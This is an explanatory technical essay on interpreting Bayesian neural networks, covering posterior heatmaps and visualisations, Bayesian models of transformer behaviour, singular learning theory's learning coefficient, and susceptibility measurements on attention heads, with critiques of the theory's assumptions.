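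They differ in the small changes they allow. Someone can edit the table's answer to 3 + 4 and leave the other 24 questions alone, whereas any edit to the shared list that affects one question affects all 25. Adding the same amount to all five scores in a list has no effect after the softmax, so each list allows four independent changes. In general, the number of independent local changes to the predictions is

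$$r_{\text{lookup}}=p^2(p-1),\qquad r_{\text{shared}}=p-1 .$$

For p = 5 that is 100 against 4, and for p = 11 it is 1,210 against 10.

To see why predictions can't fix this number, write u for a small change to the stored scores and A for the matrix that converts it into changes in the output scores. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is then approximately

$$K(u)\approx\tfrac12\,u^{\top}A^{\top}F A\,u .$$

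The matrix F depends only on the original predictions and on how often each question comes up, so it is the same for both mechanisms. The number of independent changes is the rank of A, which depends on what the mechanism allows to vary. Lžičar proves that when p = 5, A can have any rank from 0 to 100 for the same predictions.

Even knowing the weights isn't enough, because the count also depends on which changes the researcher considers. If a network uses the shared rule but has enough freedom to change each answer separately, the count can be 4 or 100. An ordinary network trained on all 25 questions had a count of 100 when every weight could vary, and 4 when Lžičar kept only changes of the shared kind. Networks with random, untrained weights gave the same two counts, so the counts reflect the architecture and the researcher's choice and aren't evidence that the network learned a rule in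 training. The same choice affects any description of the posterior's local geometry.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

A researcher therefore needs outside evidence for a proposed mechanism. Lžičar tested one way to get such evidence, using transformers whose workings were known because a tool called Tracr had compiled them from two short programs. Both programs marked every "b" that directly follows an "a". One checked the two letters together, while the other checked them separately and combined the results. The programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 test strings.

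In these transformers, each intermediate result that Lžičar studied corresponds to a pair of directions in activation space. Removing the correct pair changed the output at 17 of the 98 positions. Lžičar tested whether adjusting the strength of the signal along each direction of a candidate pair could reproduce the change in the scores. He fitted the adjustments on three quarters of the strings and measured the relative error (0 is a perfect match) on the rest.

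At all four intermediate steps, the correct pair had an error of practically zero, and every incorrect pair taken from the programs' own features had an error of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. A researcher who tries many candidates without knowing the right one could easily accept a wrong pair because its error is small.

The negative controls show that the test works only at some points in the network and only with a restricted set of changes. At the final output, all 500 random pairs matched the target as well as the correct pair did. When Lžičar let the two directions mix freely, instead of only varying in strength, almost every random pair tied with the correct one at three of the four intermediate steps. The test also relied on a target supplied by the compiler, and no such target exists for an ordinary trained network.

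### Heatmaps from many networks

Attempts to explain Bayesian neural networks have mostly taken tools made for single networks and applied them to many posterior samples. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, did this with heatmaps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the output. A simple version multiplies the pixel's value by the gradient:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x;w)}{\partial x_i}.$$

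Each sampled network gives its own heatmap, so the posterior over weights produces a distribution over heatmaps. The researchers then took a percentile of the heatmap values at each pixel. If the 5th percentile is positive, the pixel counted in favour of the class in about 95% of the sampled networks.

For one photograph of a castle, the standard heatmap also marked a lamppost as evidence for "castle", but the 5th-percentile map did not. To check that the 5th-percentile maps were better, Bykov and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random values. The score for the correct class fell faster when they used the 5th-percentile map to choose the pixels than when they used the standard one.

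The best percentile depends on the use. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) tested an ensemble of 100 networks on digits pasted onto photographs. The 5th-percentile maps placed 99.99% of their positive relevance on the digit. The 95th-percentile maps placed 77% there but covered more of the digit. A higher percentile would suit a doctor who mustn't miss a tumour, and in images of lung tissue, the AUROC for locating cancer cells rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th.

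A percentile map may not describe any actual network. If half the networks recognise a cat by its ears and half by its whiskers, the 5th-percentile map may show neither feature and the 95th-percentile map may show both. The 2021 paper therefore also groups similar heatmaps. This produced seven groups for one picture of trousers.

Heatmaps can also reveal a shortcut that the networks share. In one well-known collection of photographs, many pictures of horses carry a watermark. The 5th-percentile map gave the watermark high relevance, so about 95% of the sampled networks treated it as evidence of a horse. Mutual information would not have revealed the shortcut, because the networks agreed. A person still has to look at the map and realise that a watermark has nothing to do with horses.

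A heatmap shows how much each part of the input influences the output. A red circle's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the map may look much the same whether the network relies on colour or shape. The formula above uses only the function's gradient, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same map, even if their mechanisms differ. Some other heatmap methods also use the internal weights, so they can produce different maps for two such networks, but the difference doesn't identify how either network computes the function.

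### Pictures of what each network responds to

*Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2022) examined a network's general behavior rather than its response to one image. The researchers started from noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's score for a class, producing an image of what the network responds to most strongly.

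They drew ten networks by Monte Carlo dropout and made such a picture of "farm" for each. Four of the networks classified a photograph of a farm correctly, and six labelled it "barn" or "vegetable garden". The pictures from most of those six contained animals or fur, while the pictures from the other four did not. When the researchers pasted a tiny sheep into the photograph, all ten networks labelled it "farm". This is good evidence that the pictures showed something the six networks relied on, though a patch of the same size without an animal would have been a useful control.

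The team also trained a separate network to measure how much the pictures differ in content. Across 100 groups of 100 sampled networks, this variety correlated at 0.83 with the average predictive entropy. The variety also depended strongly on the approximation to the posterior. For "farm", a Laplace approximation gave two clusters of pictures, dropout gave five to seven, and an ensemble of SWAG fits gave about ten. Dropout's pictures varied the most overall. The number of "strategies" counted this way therefore partly reflects the inference method.

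These pictures explain variation between samples in terms a person can understand. They reveal no more about the network's internal workings than the heatmaps do, because they maximise its final output for "farm". Two networks that compute the same function would have the same ideal picture.

### Whether mean-field networks avoid complex concepts

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, make a claim that seems to concern what a network contains. In their terms, a concept is a set of input parts that affect the output only in combination. They measure it by masking parts of the input. For eyes and a mouth, the strength of the combination is

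$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{eyes})-v(\text{mouth})+v(\text{neither}),$$

where v is the network's score for the correct class when only those parts are visible. If the four scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the combination contributes 3. A similar formula covers larger sets, and a concept is more complex the more parts it has.

The argument that mean-field training weakens complex concepts has three steps. First, random noise in the weights has nearly the same effect on a network's activations as noise added to its inputs and early layers. The researchers checked this by experiment. Second, noise disturbs larger combinations more. If s is the size of the noise relative to the effect of masking, the variance of a concept with k parts is, in the simplest case, proportional to

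$$(1+s^2)^k-1 .$$

With s = 0.3, this is 0.09 for one part and 1.37 for ten. Third, the less stable a concept is, the less strongly a network trained under noise learns it. In the experiments, complex concepts were weaker in mean-field networks than in ordinary ones, even when both had reached the same training accuracy.

The proof relies on simplifications, such as treating concepts as independent of one another. Ren and colleagues point out that a mean-field network can learn a complex concept by reducing the noise in its weights if the task requires it. They studied only mean-field networks, so the result may come from the mean-field approximation and not from Bayesian averaging.

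The formula for their concepts also uses only the network's scores on masked inputs, so a lookup table and a shared rule with the same scores would encode the same concepts. The result is useful for describing how parts of the input act together, but it doesn't describe the computation that combines them.

### Starting from a Bayesian model of behaviour

In *Bayes-ed*, a talk given in February 2026, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes first finding a Bayesian model that predicts the behaviour of an ordinary network with fixed weights. The next step is to ask how the network's internal representations would have to be organised to support that behaviour.

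The proposal builds on *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which studied how transformers learn from examples in their input. In one task, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%. A "memorizing" predictor assumes the new urn is one of these two. A "generalizing" predictor allows any proportion of red. After six red balls and four blue, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.76, and the generalizing predictor gives it 0.58.

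Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two,

$$h=\pi M+(1-\pi)G,$$

where M is the memorizing prediction and G the generalizing one. The weight π depends on how well each strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions not used for the fit, without any access to the weights. With more varied training tasks, the transformers behaved more like the generalizing predictor. At intermediate levels of variety they started out close to it and moved towards memorizing as training continued.

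Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish this explanation of why a network adopts a strategy from an account of how the network carries it out. If π is 0.5, the predicted probability of red is 0.67. A transformer could compute both predictions and mix them, or it could get 0.67 from a single calculation that never produces either prediction.

The model can still narrow the search for how the network computes its predictions. The memorizing predictor needs only the difference between the number of red and blue balls, so it gives red a probability of 0.76 both after six red and four blue and after 51 red and 49 blue. The generalizing predictor gives 0.58 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, so it needs more than the difference. A researcher who knows which predictor fits the network's behaviour therefore knows what information to look for in the activations. The researcher could then test the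 mechanism directly by changing that information and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Lubana concludes that no single interpretability tool suits every network, and that researchers should choose a tool based on the network's behaviour. The talk reports a case study in which a simple version of this approach cut false claims by an open language model by 58%, at a hundredth of the cost of having a leading model judge the answers. This shows that the approach can be useful, but a method can improve a network's behaviour even if the Bayesian model doesn't correctly describe the network's mechanism.

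The approach also depends on the network's behaviour being Bayesian, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss can't establish this. A stricter check applies when the order of the observations doesn't matter. A Bayesian predictor's current probability must then equal the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each observation. In the urn example, the generalizing predictor's 7/12 probability of red would become 8/13 after a red ball and 7/13 after a blue one, and 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12. The paper cites work from 2024 that found language models violating this condition.

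*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary language, so tests on it can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb. Researchers therefore often use small artificial tasks. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses sequences generated by a hidden cause with two visible effects, and tests the transformers on contexts held out from training. It concludes that they track the evidence about the cause by the same mechanism in different contexts.

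## What the distribution over weights says about internal structure

The previous section described two networks that made identical predictions from colour, although one also computed shape and gave it a weight of zero. Changing that weight to 0.1 changes the network's predictions, whereas the other network has no shape signal for such a weight to act on. The way predictions respond to small changes in the weights therefore provides information about the mechanism. A posterior over weights depends on these responses because it covers the weights near each solution as well as the solution itself.

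Some uncertainty about the weights never affects predictions, such as the continuous range of splits that Rügamer found in networks with surplus units. Someone who only wants error bars can ignore this uncertainty, but singular learning theory (SLT) treats it as information. Sumio Watanabe developed SLT to describe Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function.

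### Measuring a solution by volume

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss (the average negative log-likelihood) exceeds the minimum by w². The weights with an excess loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01, a length of 0.02. If the excess is w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a length of 0.2, because w⁴ is much flatter near zero. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10.

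The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this rate of shrinkage. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a solution w* whose loss is at most ε higher than that of w*. Then

$$\lambda=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\log V(\varepsilon)}{\log\varepsilon},$$

so V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Baker, in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain*, describes it in the same way, as a measure of how rapidly the volume falls with the loss threshold. If the loss curves upwards in every direction of a space of d weights, λ is d/2. A lower value means that the data constrain the weights less tightly.

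Flat-bottomed losses are common in neural networks because weights in successive layers multiply each other. For example, a network that outputs w₁w₂x and has to learn to output zero has a loss proportional to (w₁w₂)². If either weight is zero, changing the other leaves the loss at zero. With both weights between −1 and 1, the region where (w₁w₂)² is below 0.0001 has an area of 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the loss w₁² + w₂².

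The Laplace approximation can't describe such cases. A loss of w⁴, for example, has no curvature at zero, so the fitted variance is infinite, while the true posterior with 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Furman says this failure is why the theory needs such heavy mathematics, and adds from memory that real networks often have no curvature in about 90% of directions.

Some of this flatness, such as the freedom to rescale a ReLU unit's weights, comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on the function the network has learned. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet distinguishes trivial symmetries of the weights from the degeneracy that matters. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect λ, since it produces a distant copy of the solution with the same surroundings.

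### How the coefficient enters the posterior

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the average of e^(−nL_n(w)) over that region under the prior, where n is the number of examples and L_n the loss on them. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates the negative logarithm of this average for a small region around a solution w*:

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n .$$

A region with a lower F_n has a higher posterior probability. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of solution 1 are roughly n^(λ₂ − λ₁). For the losses w⁴ and w² with 10,000 examples, the formula gives odds of 10 to 1, and direct integration gives 10.2 to 1.

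A solution that fits slightly worse can also dominate the posterior until there is enough data. Suppose its loss is 0.001 nats per example higher but its λ is lower by 5. With 10,000 examples, the worse fit lowers its log posterior weight by 10 relative to the better-fitting solution, but the lower λ raises it by 46, so the worse-fitting solution dominates. Above about 55,000 examples, the better-fitting solution dominates instead. The posterior can therefore move from one solution to another as data accumulate, even though neither solution changes.

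This bears on the dispute over vague priors, where the posterior odds between two functions depended on how large a region of weights computes each one. The coefficient describes how that size affects the odds when n is large. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and Murfet and Troiani (2026) caution in *Programs as Singularities* that these terms may matter a great deal when the "weights" are programs.

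### Programs that compute the same function

Murfet and Troiani study programs because a program's internal structure is explicit. They use Turing machines, simple model computers that read one symbol at a time and follow a table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which state to enter next and which way to move. To create a continuous weight space, they let each table entry be random, as if the computer running the program sometimes misread it. Ordinary programs are the points in this space where every misreading has probability zero.

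The volume around a program then depends on how much misreadings affect its answers. Suppose three entries are misread with probabilities a, b and c, and three programs all give the right answer when no entry is misread.

| Program | Probability of a wrong answer, for small a, b, c | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all three entries | a + b + c | 3/2 |
| Takes a majority vote of the three | ab + ac + bc | 3/4 |
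| Uses one entry and ignores the others | a | 1/2 |

Here the loss is the square of the error probability. Murfet and Troiani prove that this gives the same coefficient as the actual loss. With 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the majority vote over the program that needs all three entries by a factor of roughly 1,000, although their predictions are identical. It favours the program that ignores two entries over the majority vote by a further factor of about 10.

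In general, let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i changes the answer to input x. If H is the squared error probability averaged over inputs, its curvature at a correct program is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\mathbb E_x\big[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\big].$$

If misreading an entry never changes an answer, that entry adds no curvature. If two entries affect the same inputs in the same proportions, the curvature is also zero along the direction in which changes to the two cancel out.

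Murfet and Troiani analyzed a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, running it for two steps on six short strings. Only four of the 30 directions in its weight space had any curvature. Single misreadings had no effect along 24 of the others, and the remaining two were trade-offs. One of the four curved directions corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in its "accept" state after it has found an A, a rule one would expect to be essential.

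They conclude that the posterior can distinguish between programs that compute the same function, a view they call structural Bayesianism. The general argument supports this, as the majority vote illustrates. Their direct comparison of two programs for the A-detecting task is less informative, because both had the same curvature in the one direction compared. A shared λ also doesn't show that two networks work the same way, since λ is a single number and very different mechanisms can have the same value.

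The geometry also depends on how the computer runs the program. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a computer that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of carrying out the steps. The geometry then does not reflect the structure of the skipped part. Lžičar found something similar for modular addition, where the count of local changes depended on which changes the researcher allowed. Comparisons of λ are therefore meaningful only within one architecture and one set of variable weights.

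### Susceptibility as a covariance

A single coefficient for a whole network doesn't show what each part does. Researchers compute a refined version for one part of the network or one kind of data. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland discusses this version and its use in finding a circuit in a language model. Susceptibilities extend this idea by measuring how a quantity tied to one component changes when the training data change slightly.

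Let L be the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on some other text, such as legal opinions. Replacing a small share h of the data with that text changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Around a trained network w*, the local posterior is

$$p_h(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\big[L(w)+h\,\Delta L(w)\big]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The factor β sets how strongly the data count, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w*. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of a quantity φ(w) under this distribution, which is the integral of φ times the exponential divided by the integral of the exponential. At h = 0, differentiating the numerator gives −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and differentiating the denominator gives nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

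$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0}=-\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

The right-hand side uses only the original posterior, so a researcher can estimate the response to new data without retraining or resampling. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable networks, the first with φ = 0.1 and ΔL = 0.5, and the second with φ = 0.3 and ΔL = 0.1. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so χ is 0.02. Changing the data directly, with nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, raises the average of φ from 0.2 to 0.206. Dividing this increase by nβh gives 0.006/(30 × 0.01), which is also 0.02.

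Physicists have long used the same identity to study materials. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) demonstrates it on a simulated grid of tiny magnets, divided in half by a wall with one small gap. At a moderate temperature, one magnet's covariance with the total for its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the total for the other half, so covariances alone revealed the wall. Near a critical temperature, long-range correlations passed through the gap, and the ratio fell towards 1. How clearly covariances reveal a structure can therefore depend on the sampling temperature.

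### Sampling around one trained network

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the method to attention heads. For each head, they kept all the other weights fixed and defined φ as the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights moved. The average of φ is closely related to the usual estimate of the local learning coefficient,

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\langle L\rangle-L(w^*)\big).$$

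Without the pull towards w*, this gives the correct values of 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A head's susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which its own coefficient changes as the data shift.

The data change can be as small as giving extra weight to one token (a word or word fragment) in one context. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. Once each head's average has been subtracted, a negative susceptibility means changes to the head that make the token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive value as the head hindering that prediction.

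To estimate these numbers, they started four SGLD chains at the trained network and took 100 samples from each. They did this once for each head, varying only that head's weights, and once varying all the weights. They also tested a whole-dataset version, which should equal the average over tokens multiplied by the share of new data. With a share of 0.1, the slope of the average against the whole-dataset version should be 10, and they measured 9.8. This supports the sampling procedure, though not any interpretation of the results.

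### What the responses showed in a small transformer

The model was a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, eight attention heads in each layer, and no other processing layers between the two layers. It had learned to predict the next token in a large mixture of text and code. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns of response that accounted for most of the variation.

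To interpret the components, they checked how often the tokens with the strongest responses fell into six categories: word starts, word parts, word ends, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. In an induction pattern, a pair of tokens that rarely occur together appears again. For instance, if "Ada Quill" appeared earlier in a text, "Quill" is a good guess the next time "Ada" appears.

| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Heads | Main tokens |
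|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike | Word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Induction patterns against word ends |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Includes three known bracket-matching heads | Closing brackets |

Baker and colleagues take the first component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. This component is nearly the same for every head, so it distinguishes kinds of token but can't show where in the network any of the computation happens.

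The second component separates the heads in the induction circuit from the rest. Earlier experiments had identified five heads in this circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. The component had positive values for exactly those five and negative values for the other eleven. Each layer's eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the researchers' choice of which components to interpret. The positive group also matched the induction circuit in three more models trained from different random starts.

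A component with 0.39% of the variance can still be real. This one accounts for 45% of the variation that remains in the second layer after the first component, and it barely changed when the researchers drew new samples of tokens. But the circuit was already known, so the result is more useful as a test of the method than as new information about the model. The third component gives weaker support, because its heads and tokens only partly match bracket matching.

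A separate analysis tracked how the whole-dataset responses changed during training. It again distinguished the second layer's two induction heads from its other six heads, which mostly help predict common short sequences, but it did not group the whole five-head circuit into one component.

Some individual responses depended on context, which averaging would hide. For one first-layer head, the token "to" had positive susceptibility as an ordinary English word but negative susceptibility inside commands for typesetting mathematics. So the head affects the two uses differently, but we can't infer from this what it computes in either case.

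### Clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Murfet and colleagues studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities across the model's components and found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set.

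Gordon and colleagues take the overlap between the groups found by changing weights and those found by reading activations as validation. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods analyse responses to the same kind of text. The groups may be similar because the text contains those patterns, even if neither method has identified how the network handles them.

Estimating susceptibilities is affordable for larger models. Baker and colleagues did it for all 384 heads of models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, which cost about $2,000 for one saved version of the smaller model and about $5,000 for one of the larger. They expect principal components to be too simple for such models and leave open whether more complex analysis will reveal more complex structure.

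### How local the measurements are

The local posterior differs from the one that Bayes' rule gives for the whole network. Baker and colleagues sampled only near w* because sampling all of weight space is infeasible, and chains tend to stay near their starting points anyway. They defend this by arguing that people want to understand the particular network they trained. However, one can't tell from these samples whether the data favour this network's mechanism over a different one elsewhere in weight space.

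The sampling settings matter as well. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The loss is an average per token, so the data count only as much as 30 predicted tokens. If the loss along some direction is aw², the estimated coefficient for that direction is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{30a}{60a+300}.$$

With a = 100, this gives 0.48, close to the correct 0.5. With a = 1, it gives 0.08, because the artificial pull constrains the weight far more than the data do. Directions that the data constrain only weakly therefore contribute very little to the measurement. Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is their main limitation and that the effect of these settings is poorly understood.

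The susceptibility is also a first-order quantity, the slope of the response at the original data. A large change in the data may move the network to another region, where the slope no longer applies. Response sizes are also hard to compare across datasets, because the same h represents a larger change when the dataset is more unusual.

The interpretation of the signs has less support than the grouping of heads. Baker and colleagues found almost no relation between susceptibilities and the heads' direct effects on token scores, although a head that helps to predict a token might be expected to raise that token's score directly. The slopes were positive for some heads and negative for others. Susceptibilities also had a negligible correlation with the change in a token's loss when a head was ablated (switched off).

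The lack of correlation between susceptibilities and ablation has been taken as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. It could equally mean that one of the measures is a poor guide to what a head does for a given token. Ablation has known faults, since it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head. Yet the labels that make the components interpretable, such as "induction" and "bracket-matching", came largely from ablation. The two methods' results agree for groups of heads but not for individual tokens, so the evidence for the groups is stronger.

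### Whether the theory holds at realistic data sizes

The free energy formula is accurate when n, the number of training examples, is large enough, but physicists object that real networks never have that many. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, for networks with very many weights, guaranteeing accuracy may take a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob also points out that a tiny change to the loss can remove exact flatness. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.000001w², the true λ is 1/2 because the second term dominates close enough to zero. But the interval where the loss is below 0.0001 is still about 0.2 long, as it would be for w⁴ alone, so measurements at that tolerance would suggest that λ is 1/4.

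Factorising a matrix into two smaller ones raises the same difficulty. The theory makes a clear prediction when some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. Vaintrob notes that in trained networks the values mostly decline gradually, with no gap between the small ones and the large ones. Treating the small values as zero then gives the wrong growth of the free energy with n. Vaintrob makes a related argument about networks that learn modular addition.

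A later post, Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, studies a network with one input and 128 hidden units whose target output is zero everywhere. The network's output is a sum of components whose sizes fall off very quickly, and only those large enough to affect the loss by about 1/n are detectable with n examples. The measured coefficient should therefore grow slowly, roughly with the square of log n, and reach its theoretical limit only at an astronomical number of examples. A sampling experiment agreed with the predicted growth.

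The post gave the limit as 64. A reader and Watanabe objected that the true value is much lower. Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that realistic data sets still fall far short of the limit. The reader largely agreed, but noted that the argument holds only if the coefficient grows with the network's width. Vaintrob conceded that it doesn't in a two-layer linear network.

Defenders of the theory reply that scientists routinely use such approximations, and that experiments have to settle where they work. That is reasonable, but finding a useful pattern in λ̂ doesn't show that the theoretical limit explains it. The example of w⁴ + 0.000001w² shows that a measurement can be informative at one scale and still differ from the limit.

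The objection is much weaker against susceptibilities, because the covariance formula is exact for any smooth change to the loss and doesn't rely on large n or flat-bottomed valleys. Vaintrob calls Baker and colleagues' result elegant and considers λ̂ a well-grounded measurement at a finite scale, but denies that either depends on singular learning theory. The theoretical link between these measurements and how the posterior weights different solutions remains in doubt.

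### What causal intervention adds

Susceptibilities involve a limited intervention. When only one head's weights move, any change in a token's loss must come from that head. The samples can therefore show that a head affects certain predictions, but they don't show what information the head receives, how it processes that information, or which later parts of the network use the result.

In the usual account of the induction circuit, a first-layer head records which token came before each position. A second-layer head uses this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current token, then copies the token that followed it. The second principal component puts both heads in the same group, but this doesn't show that one uses the other's output, because two heads that respond to the same tokens independently could also end up in one group.

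To test the account, a researcher could run the model on two texts and copy the first head's record from one run into the other, much as He and colleagues did with whole heads. If the account is right, the second head should attend to the position indicated by the copied record, and the predicted token should change to match. Copying an unrelated signal of the same size should not have that effect. This test requires a specific hypothesis, and susceptibilities could help narrow down which heads to examine.

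Elliott and Murfet describe another possible intervention, called patterning. Since the table of susceptibilities gives the approximate effect of each data change on each component, inverting it gives a data change that should produce a chosen effect. Retraining on the altered data would test whether slopes measured around one network predict the effects of training. If a targeted change weakened the induction heads without affecting the bracket-matching heads, that would be good evidence that the groups correspond to parts that can be adjusted separately. Researchers would still have to trace the signals between heads to learn how those parts work.
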